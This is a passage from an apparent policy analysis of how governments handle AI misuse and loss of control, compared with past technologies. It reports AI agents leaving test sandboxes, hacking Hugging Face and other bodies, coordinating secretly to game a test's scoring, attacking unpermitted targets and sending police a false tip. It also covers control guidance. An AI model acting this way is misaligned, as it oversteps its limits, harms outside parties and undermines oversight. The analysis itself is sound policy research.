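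The center is also small. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) puts its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Federal grants for drone defenses at the World Cup were 25 times the center's budget. The government hired a director in April 2026 and fired him within days, and his replacement resigned a few months later. The head of NIST is now also the center's acting director. The center has stopped publishing its test results, and in August Congress began asking why.

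Two former officials anonymously told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the center's staff to report informally to one of its offices. Critics worry that political appointees could soften findings that embarrass the industry. Others think that being closer to the president might bring the center more money, which it needs.

### Laws that name loss of control

European law and American state laws are more explicit about AI systems that act on their own. The preamble to the European Union's AI Act of 2024 mentions both misuse and misalignment, as "potential intentional misuse or unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". The Act's duties for the most capable general-purpose models have applied since August 2025.

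A code of practice, published a month earlier, describes how companies can meet these duties. A company that signs the code must assess the risks of weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control, which the code defines as "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". If a model is involved in a serious cybersecurity breach, the company must report it within five days to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models.

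The AI Office had about 125 staff in 2025, though they work on the whole AI Act. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand access to a model and to fine its developer up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It got these powers about three weeks after the first of that summer's serious incidents, and they are too new for anyone to judge how firmly it will use them.

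California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of the largest models. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The law lists three ways in which a model could cause this:

- "providing expert-level assistance" in making a weapon of mass destruction;
- carrying out a cyberattack, or acts that would be serious crimes if a person did them, with "no meaningful human oversight";
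- "evading the control of its frontier developer or user".

Misuse includes getting an AI's help to build a weapon, and misalignment includes an AI evading human control. If an AI carries out a cyberattack without human oversight, that could be either, depending on whether someone started it deliberately. California requires large developers to publish their plans for managing these risks and to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

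New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Its final version closely follows California's law but gives companies only 72 hours to report an incident, and it creates an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee them. Illinois went further with SB 315. *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a note by the law firm Crowell & Moring, identifies Illinois as the state that requires safety audits. Anyone can currently call themselves an AI auditor, but California has since passed laws that create a process for validating them. The FRONTIER Act, still a bill in Congress, would apply many of the same ideas nationwide.

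### Spies, novices and simulated networks

In the best-known case of misuse, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, disclosed in November 2025 that hackers had used Claude in an espionage campaign against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. Anthropic was highly confident that the Chinese state had sponsored the hackers, and reported that they broke into a small number of their targets. It estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, with people stepping in for a few important decisions. Some of the successes in Claude's output were false, so the hackers had to check its results. Some security researchers complained that Anthropic had published too little technical evidence for others to check its account.

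Anthropic had noticed the activity in mid-September. Over the next ten days it closed the accounts and told the authorities and the affected organisations, about a month and a half before it told the public. Within two weeks of the public disclosure, a House committee asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to testify. The company responded first because only it could see what its customers were asking Claude to do. Once it shared what it knew, the authorities had a fairly ordinary case of foreign hacking to handle.

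Britain's AI Security Institute measures how much of a cyberattack a model can carry out by itself. One of its tests is a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to take over, which the institute estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. In April 2026, within a week of Anthropic announcing its Claude Mythos Preview model, the institute reported that the model was the first to complete all 32 steps, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. Nobody was defending the simulated network, so the result doesn't show that the model could take over a well-defended one.

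In September the institute reported on a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which it had tested with the filters that block dangerous cyber requests switched off. In 29.2 per cent of simulated runs, the model attacked organisations outside its permitted targets, without being asked, by tampering with software they relied on. An earlier OpenAI model did this in 6.3 per cent of runs. The test of hacking ability therefore also produced evidence about misalignment. A company could respond to the misuse finding by keeping the filters on, but that wouldn't explain why the model attacked targets it hadn't been given.

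The most useful evidence on AI misuse in biology is a randomised trial of 153 novices, which the research group Active Site ran in a real laboratory between June and August 2025. The participants attempted tasks that together resemble building a virus from DNA. One group could use AI models and the internet, and the other could use only the internet. In the AI group, 5.2 per cent (about 4 of 77) completed all the core tasks, compared with 6.6 per cent (about 5 of 76) in the internet-only group. One more success in the AI group would have made the two rates almost equal.

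The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, but chance could explain the differences. In a pooled analysis, AI made success on a typical task an estimated 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62, so the models might have hindered people slightly or more than doubled their chances. The trial used models from mid-2025, and stronger ones have appeared since.

Companies had acted before this result. In May 2025 Anthropic tightened its safeguards for a new model because it could not rule out that the model would help novices make biological weapons. The closest government measure, the new White House policy on DNA orders, came out eighteen months later.

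### Agents outside their tests

An AI agent carries out long tasks by itself, using tools such as a web browser. From 11 to 13 July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company whose website many developers use to share AI models. OpenAI had given the agents a hacking test in an environment that was supposed to be sealed. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. Four days later, OpenAI concluded that its own agents were probably responsible.

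In late August METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, published an investigation that found about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a shared board that OpenAI had not authorised. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another. About 700 of them had joined the attack, which METR judged was meant more to learn how the test would be scored than to steal the answers.

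On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during tests dating back to April. One model had published a malicious software package, which ran on 15 outside systems. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* (2026), an opinion article by a co-founder of the security company Mitiga, gives Anthropic's explanation. According to the company, the testers had told the models they were in an offline simulation, but the machines were connected to the live internet after a misunderstanding with an outside partner.

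These cases are hard to classify. A model that breaks into a real company while treating its surroundings as a simulation has arguably done what the testers asked. Under Google DeepMind researchers' narrower definition of misalignment, this might be a mistake by the people who set up the test. The Hugging Face case looks more like misalignment, because the agents coordinated through a channel they were not supposed to have, although OpenAI had chosen a test that called for hacking.

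Other agents reached public bodies. An OpenAI agent got into the Medicare portal of Services Australia, which runs the country's public health insurance payments. OpenAI told the Australian government 84 days after the breach, having known about the access for weeks. Agents also reached forms on US State Department websites. On 18 July one of Anthropic's models sent Philadelphia police a made-up tip about an unsolved murder, and 72 days passed before anyone noticed. Google took about four months to confirm that its Gemini model had broken into three companies in May.

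Evidence can be lost during these delays. According to TechRadar, organisations typically keep their logs for 90 days. On that schedule, an Australian investigator who learned of the break-in on day 84 would have had six days before records of it began to disappear.

TechRadar counts roughly 30 incidents that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed between July and October, about half of which affected an outside party. The article's writer has his own tally of more than 80, but he sells security services and has not published the list, so the lower figure is safer. Both numbers depend mostly on what the companies chose to look for and disclose.

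### Hacking, a faulty product or something new

A TechRadar article advises victims of intrusions by AI agents to report them to the police and to CISA, the federal cyber defence agency, as they would any other intrusion. Criminal law fits these cases less well, because the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act punishes people who intentionally get into computers without permission, and nobody at OpenAI seems to have meant its agents to enter Hugging Face. When Robert Morris's worm spread further than he planned, prosecutors could at least show that he had meant to release it.

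The Justice Department's newest AI body, the Super Intelligence Task Force, hardly addresses misalignment. Attorney General Todd Blanche created it with a memorandum of 13 October 2026, and the department announced it on 5 November. (President Trump had told federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence".) Its purpose, as quoted in the National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force*, is to protect against "the misuse of SI" by foreign states, international criminal organisations, and people or companies engaged in fraud or other unlawful conduct. That list doesn't include an AI agent acting without instructions, though it might cover a reckless developer. According to ExecutiveGov's *DOJ Stands Up Task Force to Counter AI Misuse*, one of the task force's leaders, Stephen Weiss, also wants to press companies to maintain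 safeguards over how their systems behave.

Several other bodies are treating the harms as a matter of company conduct. Crowell & Moring list the Federal Trade Commission, the Securities and Exchange Commission, state attorneys general and congressional committees among those investigating AI companies more aggressively. Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into OpenAI over Hugging Face in September. Consumer and investor laws let officials punish companies that mislead people or take too little care, but these laws mostly apply after the harm has occurred and were not written for misaligned systems.

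On 16 October, three months after Hugging Face announced its break-in, NIST, NSA and CISA jointly issued guidance for AI developers. The document, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), introduced the term "SI control incident". It defines this as an incident in which an agent "takes significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the limits its operator has set. The AI system is the source of a control incident, rather than the target as a computer system is in an ordinary cybersecurity incident, and the harm need not involve hacking. For example, an agent could move machinery, contact outsiders or make payments without permission.

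The key word in this definition is "uninstructed". If an attacker hides a command in a web page and the agent obeys it, the agencies count the action as instructed, and therefore as misuse of the agent. The distinction is sensible, but it may be hard to apply during an incident. A hospital that finds an agent in its records won't know whether a person sent it until someone has examined the agent's logs, which its developer holds.

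Much of the guidance adapts standard security advice, such as giving an agent only the access it needs, but some of it has no equivalent in guidance on human hackers. The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* describes a practice in which developers recover from incidents during training without reinforcing the behaviour involved or making it harder to detect next time. Training rewards some behaviours over others, so a careless correction could teach a model to hide what it did.

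Developers do not have to follow any of this guidance. The agencies ask them to report control incidents voluntarily, after meeting any legal duty to report. The lawyers writing in the law review expect courts to adopt the practices as the standard for judging whether a company behaved reasonably. TechRadar's writer objects that the guidance is mainly for companies that train and test agents, although none of the outside organisations on his list was doing either.

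State law might not have required a report of the Hugging Face incident. Under SB 53, loss of control is reportable only if it causes death or injury, and nobody was hurt. A model deceiving its developer to get round controls can also be reportable, but only if this happens outside a test designed to bring out such behaviour and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The incident was a hacking test that went wrong, so a lawyer could argue either way about whether it met those conditions.

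### The accord and the Super Intelligence Force

AFP's *Trump names national intelligence chief to lead new White House AI task* (2026) reports that Trump has resisted tighter AI regulation, arguing that it could help China and that federal law enforcement can deal with people who misuse the technology. But in June 2026 he ordered a voluntary scheme for the government to examine powerful models before release, apparently because of their hacking abilities.

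After the summer's incidents, Trump also had to respond to AI systems that misbehaved without being told to. On 29 September he and the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reproduces its terms. Each company promises to monitor "the capabilities and alignment of its models" in areas such as "cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical threats", and to ensure that they "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". The listed areas mostly concern misuse, while the promise about hacking addresses what happened at Hugging Face.

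The companies also agreed to have an internal team, an outside auditor and a board committee check these controls. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the government appoints no auditor and prescribes no testing method. The administration has not said how it will check that companies comply, according to the Associated Press, and companies can limit what evaluators see or stop using them. A year earlier, CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, had described AI risk management as "a public problem in private hands". The accord leaves risk management with the companies but makes more people inside each one responsible for it.

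The administration has since added dates to the companies' commitments. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies agreed at a meeting on 3 December to have an internal team and an outside auditor by the end of the year, and minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. They would "aim" to have the board committee meet by 31 January as well.

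The companies' plan to set standards together may conflict with competition law. Plaintiffs have already sued them for allegedly coordinating to slow down AI development, as Crowell & Moring note. A company that wants to be careful without falling behind needs its rivals to be careful too. A binding rule would achieve that without an agreement among the companies.

On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate the government's work on AI. He chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead it. Clayton is a former Wall Street lawyer with no background in technology. The other leaders are the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the federal personnel office. Trump gave the force two tasks, keeping America ahead in AI and protecting Americans' interests, and his announcement did not mention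 misuse or loss of control.

Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026) adds that the force will review how agencies learn of AI-related hacks and system failures, and recommend how the government could respond better, including with powers it already has. The force's report is due after 120 days, in early February 2027. Until then, the force mainly lets its member agencies talk to one another, though those agencies have plenty of staff and legal power of their own.

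### The test of an owner

The table applies the four parts of the test to the main bodies and laws. It omits police forces and intelligence agencies because their general duty to stop crime and espionage covers criminals and spies who use AI.

| Body or law | Misuse | Loss of control | Staff and money | Legal power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain's AI Security Institute | "serious AI risks with security implications" | In its research agenda, absent from the announcement of its new name | Over 100 technical staff, about £66 million a year | None |
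| US center (CAISI, now CAISSI) | "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons | "SI control incident", since October 2026 | $10 million a year, no permanent head | None |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | "intentional misuse" | "unintended issues of control" | AI Office, about 125 people for the whole act | Access to models and fines, since August 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | "expert-level assistance" with weapons | "evading the control" of developer or user | Existing state offices | Fines up to $1 million per violation |
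| New York's RAISE Act | Much as in California | Much as in California | New office in the financial regulator | Fines, from January 2027 |
| White House accord | "cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical threats" | Access to systems "in unintended ways" | The companies' own | None |
| Super Intelligence Force | Not named in Trump's announcement | Not named in Trump's announcement | Four senior officials with other jobs | Recommendations only |
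| Justice Department task force | "the misuse of SI" | Not in its stated purpose | Prosecutors and FBI agents | Criminal and civil cases |

American institutions are responsible for misuse on all four counts, at least after someone has committed a crime. For loss of control, the European AI Office comes closest, with a written mandate, some staff and the power to fine. Two US states have legal power but only a few officials to use it. The US federal agency with the right expertise has $10 million and cannot order companies to do anything.

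### Who pays for alignment research

A regulator can fine a company for losing control of a model, but someone still has to research how to keep models under control. Most of that research happens inside the companies, which don't publish what they spend on it. They have a commercial reason to do some of it, since a model that ignores its instructions is hard to sell, but their commitment can change quickly. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had then secured to a team working on aligning superhuman systems. The team's two leaders left in May 2024, and the company dissolved the team. *Fortune* reported that the team had never received the promised share.

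The largest public fund with alignment in its name is the British institute's Alignment Project. It began in July 2025 with £15 million and had £27 million by February 2026, when it announced grants to 60 projects in eight countries. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million, and other backers include Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon's cloud business and the Canadian government's AI safety institute.

Philanthropic funding is on a similar scale. Early in 2025 Open Philanthropy, a foundation now called Coefficient Giving, offered $40 million in a single call for technical research on AI safety, slightly more than the Alignment Project's total funding at current exchange rates. The American center would need its entire budget of $10 million a year for four years to match that call.

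Grants don't give researchers access to systems that AI companies run internally. University researchers can study models that anyone can download, but the agents that broke into Hugging Face ran on OpenAI's own machines, and METR could investigate them only because OpenAI let it.

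## The five responses compared: how long they took and why

Britain and the United States announced their AI institutes within a year of ChatGPT's release in November 2022. That was faster than most of the earlier responses, although the lags across the five cases vary widely depending on which stage one measures to.

### The lags in one table

The figures in the table are differences between calendar years, so they may differ by up to a year from those given with each case. A minus sign means the event came before the demonstration. Where officials handled two dangers separately, each has its own row.

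| Technology and danger | Demonstration | Official recognition | Dedicated rule or body | Enforced binding rule | Serious misuse or harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber intrusion | 1967 | 1967 − 1967 = 0 | 1984 − 1967 = 17 | 1989 − 1967 = 22 | 1986 − 1967 = 19 |
| Recombinant DNA, weapons | 1972 | 1975 − 1972 = 3 | 1980 − 1972 = 8 | None | 1971 − 1972 = −1 |
| Recombinant DNA, accidents | 1972 | 1974 − 1972 = 2 | 1974 − 1972 = 2 | 1977 − 1972 = 5 | None documented |
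| Cryptography | 1976 | 1976 − 1976 = 0 | 1980 − 1976 = 4 | 1978 − 1976 = 2 | 2010 − 1976 = 34 or more |
| Synthetic biology, research | 2001 | 2004 − 2001 = 3 | 2004 − 2001 = 3 | 2015 − 2001 = 14 (grants only) | None documented |
| Synthetic biology, DNA orders | 2002 | 2006 − 2002 = 4 | 2010 − 2002 = 8 | 2027 − 2002 = 25 (grants only) | None documented |
| Drones, attacks | 2013 | 2004 − 2013 = −9 | 2016 − 2013 = 3 | 2018 − 2013 = 5 | 2016 − 2013 = 3 |
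| Drones, air safety | 2013 | 2007 − 2013 = −6 | 2012 − 2013 = −1 | 2015 − 2013 = 2 | No fatal collision known in the US |

In every row, officials recognised the danger within four years of the demonstration, and sometimes before it. The long delays came between recognition and a binding rule, and lasted 22 years for hacking, 21 for DNA orders and 14 for drone attacks. Better warning would probably have shortened these delays only a little.

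If we count each technology once and use DNA orders to represent synthetic biology, the lags from demonstration to a dedicated rule or body against misuse are 3, 4, 8, 8 and 17 years, with a median of 8.

Several entries depend on a judgement, and two of those judgements change the lags substantially. Dating hacking from the Milwaukee teenagers of 1983 cuts the lag to a dedicated rule to one year and the lag to a binding rule to six. Dating drones from the transatlantic model aircraft of 2003 adds ten years to both lags. Smaller disagreements change a figure by about a year. Vermeer, for example, dates the American guidelines on recombinant DNA to 1975, the year of the Asilomar conference, though NIH issued them in June 1976.

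The choice of dates also affects whether institutions appear to have become faster. In order of demonstration, the lags to a dedicated rule against misuse are 17, 8, 4, 8 and 3 years, which looks like gradual improvement. With the alternative dates for hacking and drones, the order of the cases changes and the lags are 8, 4, 1, 8 and 13 years, which looks like institutions slowing down. Both sets of dates are defensible, so the record doesn't show a trend in either direction. The lags to a binding rule show no trend even with the original dates. They are 22, 2, 25 and 5 years, and the second case never led to a binding rule.

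### Who acted first, and in which direction they erred

| Technology | Who acted first | What set off the main rules | Main error | Danger that got an owner first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber intrusion | A researcher, then the Pentagon for its own secrets | A film, a student's worm, large thefts | Too little help for private victims | Misuse, mainly of government computers |
| Recombinant DNA | Researchers | A planned experiment | Too little attention to weapons | Accidents |
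| Cryptography | A security agency | Published papers | Too much control | Misuse |
| Synthetic biology | Companies and private groups, for DNA orders | The anthrax letters, the bird flu papers, laboratory accidents | Too little binding law | Misuse |
| Drones | The air-safety regulator | Growing sales, then the World Cup | Too many restrictions on defenders | Accidents |

Cryptography was the only case in which a security agency moved first, and there the technology threatened the agency's own work. It was also the fastest response to misuse and the one that officials most clearly had to reverse. The export rule on intrusion software, by contrast, came late but was much improved. The speed of a response is therefore poor evidence of its quality.

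For recombinant DNA and drones, an institution took responsibility for accidents before anyone took responsibility for deliberate misuse. In both cases, a civilian agency already dealt with the people who might cause an accident, through research grants or aviation rules, and most of those people wanted to comply. The order was reversed for hacking. The Pentagon began planning defenses against spies in 1967, but nobody was in charge of the cleanup when the Morris worm ran out of control 21 years later.

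Leung's Oxford thesis, *Who will govern artificial intelligence?* (2019), separates malicious use from accidents and from "structural" risks, which come from competitors' pressure on one another. For example, if every company cuts its safety testing for fear of losing ground, the danger grows without anyone intending it. The thesis counts as accidents cases where a system behaves against the intentions of its builder or user, so by that definition misaligned AI would fall in the same category as an escaped microbe.

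### Five explanations of delay

Institutions noticed a danger quickly when it already fell within their job. The NSA took four months to assess Diffie and Hellman's work, and the FBI began investigating the Berkeley break-ins as soon as they became a spy case. Similarly, Leung found that law increasingly constrained companies as biotechnology and cryptography matured, but not in aerospace, where aviation law already existed. Aviation law also helps explain why drones got safety rules so early.

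A mandate also limits what an institution looks for, as the NSA's long neglect of American businesses showed. This explanation fits the cases best of the five, but it explains the aim of a response at least as well as its speed.

**A physical point of control.** Vermeer argues that governments find it much easier to control things than knowledge, and the spread of PGP supports this. In the volume Harris edited, Herbert Lin argues that hacking has no "choke points" because it needs no rare material or special laboratory, only an ordinary computer and a skill that people can learn in many ways.

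This is a persuasive account of what a rule can achieve once it exists, but it explains timing poorly. Made-to-order DNA is a physical product that comes from a limited number of companies, so it has one of the best points of control in the five cases, yet it has had the longest wait for a binding rule.

**Private ownership.** Leung reports that the Pentagon's share of American research spending fell from 40 per cent in 1987 to under 20 per cent by 2013, which left the state more dependent on companies for new technology. Private owners can delay regulation, but they can also act faster than regulators. DJI, for example, announced a block on flights over Washington within days of the drone crash at the White House.

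Private ownership seems to have slowed protection mainly where one party would have paid for it and another suffered the harm. DJI's update was cheap and protected its own reputation, whereas the contractor whose password let thieves into Target would have been paying to protect Target's customers.

An agency's interest in exploiting a weakness helps explain two of the cases, though delay is common without it. Lin writes that one reason cyber weapons lack controls is that governments find them too useful to give up. The NSA's efforts to limit strong encryption and its years of silence about EternalBlue both fit that explanation. But American agencies gained nothing from unscreened DNA orders, and Congress still hasn't required screening. Police wanted drone powers and waited years for them.

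Laws and rules often followed a shock within a year, as they did after the anthrax letters and the drone on the White House lawn. DNA orders have not led to any victims, and no statute has followed. But a shock does not always bring new rules, or rules that fit it. Britain changed its rules after the Gatwick drone incident but the United States did not, and the American law passed after the anthrax letters was a poor match for that attack.

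Nuclear history also suggests that a crisis can make politicians willing to consider a proposal without making its opponents agree to it. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) describes research on the years from 1944 to 1951, when great powers seriously discussed handing atomic technology to an international body. The shock of the bomb made the idea respectable for a while, but the Soviet Union rejected the main American plan because it saw the plan as a way to preserve American dominance.

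### Slow agencies and old laws

*Spying Blind* (2007), by the political scientist Amy Zegart, examines why American intelligence agencies did not adapt to terrorism between the end of the Cold War and the attacks of September 2001. Zegart finds that officials acted on few of the reforms that commissions and study groups urged in that period. She attributes this to the agencies' routines and cultures, politicians' weak incentives to pursue reforms that win few votes, and a fragmented system of government that gives opponents many chances to block change.

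The institutions were slow for different reasons. The FBI was used to judging computer crimes by the money lost, so it turned Stoll away when he reported a loss of 75 cents. Congress extended the counter-drone powers 12 times because that was easier than rewriting them. A single senator could hold up a bill on local police.

Zegart's account fits hacking and drones well but recombinant DNA poorly, since NIH avoided the fragmented system by attaching conditions to its own grants. It also explains inertia better than misdirected effort, such as NSA's in the 1970s, when the agency tried new approaches within a few years, including seeking legislation and negotiating with professors. Because she began with a famous failure, we can't tell from her study how often agencies adapt without anyone noticing.

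Her definition of adaptation is still useful. Under it, an agency adapts only if it changes as fast as the threats around it, so one that reforms every year can still fail to adapt.

Lawyers call the gap between quick technology and slow law the "pacing problem", the subject of a 2011 collection edited by Gary Marchant and others. *Recurring Dilemmas* (2007), by the Australian legal scholar Lyria Bennett Moses, lists other problems besides the missing law that the phrase suggests. A new technology may need a new rule, but it may also leave people unsure how an old rule applies, or make that rule too broad, too narrow or obsolete.

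All of these except the last are easy to find in the five cases. No rule covered DNA orders. Police did not know whether using a radio receiver to detect drones broke the wiretapping law. The aircraft sabotage law was too broad, because it protected a hostile drone as if it were an airliner. The list of select agents left out too much. Old laws also made some responses fast, as the patent secrecy law did in George Davida's case.

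Vermeer uses a related idea, the Collingridge dilemma. When a technology is young, its design is easy to change but nobody can see the harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, the design is hard to change. He suggests that engineers might have made internet censorship harder if they had designed the system of website addresses differently at the start.

The five cases support the part about expense more than the part about ignorance. In 1967 Ware described the main ways to break into a shared computer, and GAO warned about cheap unmanned aircraft nine years before the Phantom went on sale. People did foresee the harm, but they usually lacked the power to act. Other warnings, such as NSA's about published codes, proved exaggerated, and it was hard at the time to tell which to believe.

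### What earlier comparisons concluded

Vermeer compared nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering. He chose them because influential people were already recommending each as a model for AI, and because they differ from one another. His conclusion depends on what AI turns out to be:

- If it is very dangerous and needs scarce physical inputs, the nuclear model may help.
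- If it poses little danger, the private bodies that run the internet's standards are a better guide.
- If it is dangerous but cheap to build, he prefers the consensus among researchers that worked for genetic engineering to the controls that failed for encryption.

Recombinant DNA looks more successful in his comparison than it does here, largely because he classes genetic engineering as not dual-use and treats biological weapons as a separate subject. He also defines a failure of governance as a bad outcome caused by a breach of existing controls. That definition excludes dangers that nobody tried to control, such as those to private computers, which had no protector for decades.

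The Harris volume, a project of the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, began with the control of nuclear technology and added biology and information technology. Harris concludes that nuclear technology is the easiest of the three to govern and information technology the hardest, and that no single approach suits all of them. She argues that governments rarely accept limits on their own use of a technology unless many lives are at stake.

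Her comparison lists 27 kinds of measure, from treaties to codes of conduct. Biology had 25 of them, nuclear technology 21 and part of another, and information technology five. The count is a poor measure of control, because nuclear technology had international inspectors and biology didn't.

*Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) examines international agreements on nuclear, chemical and biological dangers and on export controls. It covers each agreement's purpose, powers, structure and record of violations, and stresses verification, enforcement and the ability to adjust as technology changes. Studying existing agreements is a sensible way to learn how to design one, but it can't show how long the world took to adopt them or what happened to technologies that never got one.

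Leung looked for technologies that, like AI, have great economic value, matter for national security and have a wide range of uses. They also had to be old enough to have passed from research into a mature industry. Aerospace, biotechnology and cryptography scored highest. In all three, she found that the state came to depend on companies for new technology while trying harder to stop them from spreading it abroad. In 2019 she predicted more export controls on AI, and by 2023 the United States had restricted exports of the hardware used to train advanced models. However, her cases are all American and two of them overlap with the five here, so her results provide only partly independent support.

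Hatz, who reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, argues that such comparisons can be useful even when the technologies differ, because they can supply concepts, widen the range of policies people will consider, or show that an approach won't transfer. I think the five cases here should be judged the same way. They can rule out some easy assumptions about what makes responses fast, but they can't forecast how long the response to AI will take.

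### The speed of AI progress

These lags don't account for how far a technology advances while officials prepare their response. In February 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated that the length of cyber tasks AI models can complete on their own, measured by the time a human expert would need, was doubling every 4.7 months. The estimate applies to tasks that models complete 80 per cent of the time with a fixed limit on how much text they can process, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*.

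The middle lag of eight years is 96 months, or about 20 doublings at one every 4.7 months. Twenty doublings would multiply the starting task length by roughly a million, so a one-hour task would become one of more than 500 working years. That is not a sensible forecast, and few attacks would need a task that long.

The result also depends heavily on the estimated doubling time. AISI's November 2025 estimate of eight months gives 12 doublings, or a factor of about 4,000. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that the research firm Lyptus estimates a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024, which gives nearly 17 doublings, or a factor of more than 100,000. A shorter lag is easier to interpret. Even the two years that the first binding rule on cryptography took would cover three doublings at AISI's slower rate, a factor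 of eight, and five at its faster rate, a factor of about 32.

Newer results suggest faster progress but don't provide a better estimate. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that two later models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, did substantially better than either trend predicted. AISI could not tell whether this marked a new trend.

In December 2026 AISI published results from Zero Energy, a simulated company network that it had spent five months designing, building and securing. The network had no deliberately planted vulnerabilities. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the target systems in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), a typical successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI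 models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) quotes AISI as seeing "no evidence" that the acceleration will slow.

Lin argued in 2016 that controls on research funding, which governments use in biology, would do little against hacking, because people seldom create cyber weapons through scientific research and testing them rarely involves hypotheses. But AISI watched the OpenAI models form hypotheses and design experiments to get past the network's defences. If the most difficult attacks come to depend on models that only a few companies can build, those companies would become a choke point that hacking never had before, but only until similar models were free to download.

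A doubling of task length does not mean that harm doubles. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards for the test, and no human defenders were watching the network. A misconfigured router also gave the models an easier start than the testers intended. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* quotes Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre warning against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation.

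Harm also requires a willing attacker, an exposed victim and usually a way to profit. Doubling the difficulty of the attacks a model can carry out doesn't double the harm if most targets are already open to easy attacks. Defenders can use the same models to find their weaknesses first. But harm could also grow faster than task length. An attack on a power grid, for example, might suddenly become possible once a model can finish one long sequence of steps. Price may matter more than either effect, because many more people can afford $168 than can hire a team of experts for weeks.

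AISI describes its results as a minimum that better tools or human help could improve on. Haigh advised organisations, among other things, to repair weaknesses within hours instead of days, though he acknowledged that none of his recommendations was new. Computer Weekly's *AI-powered cyber attacks may be just months away, warn Five Eyes* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the cyber agencies of Britain, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand warned that assumptions about cyber risk could go out of date "in months, not years". By Zegart's standard, an agency that revises its guidance once a year may no longer be adapting.

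AI also makes the start of the lag harder to date. Inc. Russia, a business news site, reports that AISI's leaders wrote to the prime minister in November 2026 about companies using their strongest models internally for months before release. Some of those models may never reach the public. The leaders also warned that AI systems that help to build their successors could speed up progress in 2027, though they called this conjecture and noted that shortages of computing power or data might prevent it. A government agency knew of the discovery of public-key cryptography years before the public did, but with AI the developer may know first. Counting from the public demonstration would then leave out the months when officials had no chance to respond.

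## Does the record support leaving AI misuse to existing institutions?

The record only partly supports leaving AI misuse to existing institutions. Security institutions have long experience with criminals and spies, and many of the defences they and private companies have built will also work against people who use AI. But the five cases give little reason to expect new defences to arrive on time, and even less when the misuser is a government. The argument for putting extra effort into misalignment has another gap, because a responsible institution that acts late may prevent no more harm than having no responsible institution.

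### Old crimes with a new tool

The argument for relying on existing institutions starts from the claim that AI misuse resembles threats they already handle. Much of the misuse so far fits that claim. The Korea Times editorial *AI's risks are no reason for panic* (2026) points out that the hacking episodes in the news involved traditional methods, used faster or with more skill. Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar point about biology in their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. Information about biological weapons is already widely available online, so they see AI-assisted bioterrorism as no more an "AI risk" than an internet risk. Rules that keep dangerous materials away from terrorists should also work against terrorists who use chatbots.

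Security software offers a good precedent for leaving AI misuse to existing institutions. Programs called fuzzers feed software huge amounts of malformed input until something breaks. For years they have searched for flaws on a scale no person could match, and anyone can download them. In a second essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, published in May 2026, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that fuzzers became mainly defensive tools, partly because a company has better access to its own systems than an attacker does.

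Criminals also have to make money from a break-in, and Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents* (AI as Normal Technology, September 2026) that this is the main obstacle for most cybercriminals, who use simple techniques. A thief who uses AI to steal 10,000 card numbers still has to get past the same bank fraud checks as any other thief to turn them into cash.

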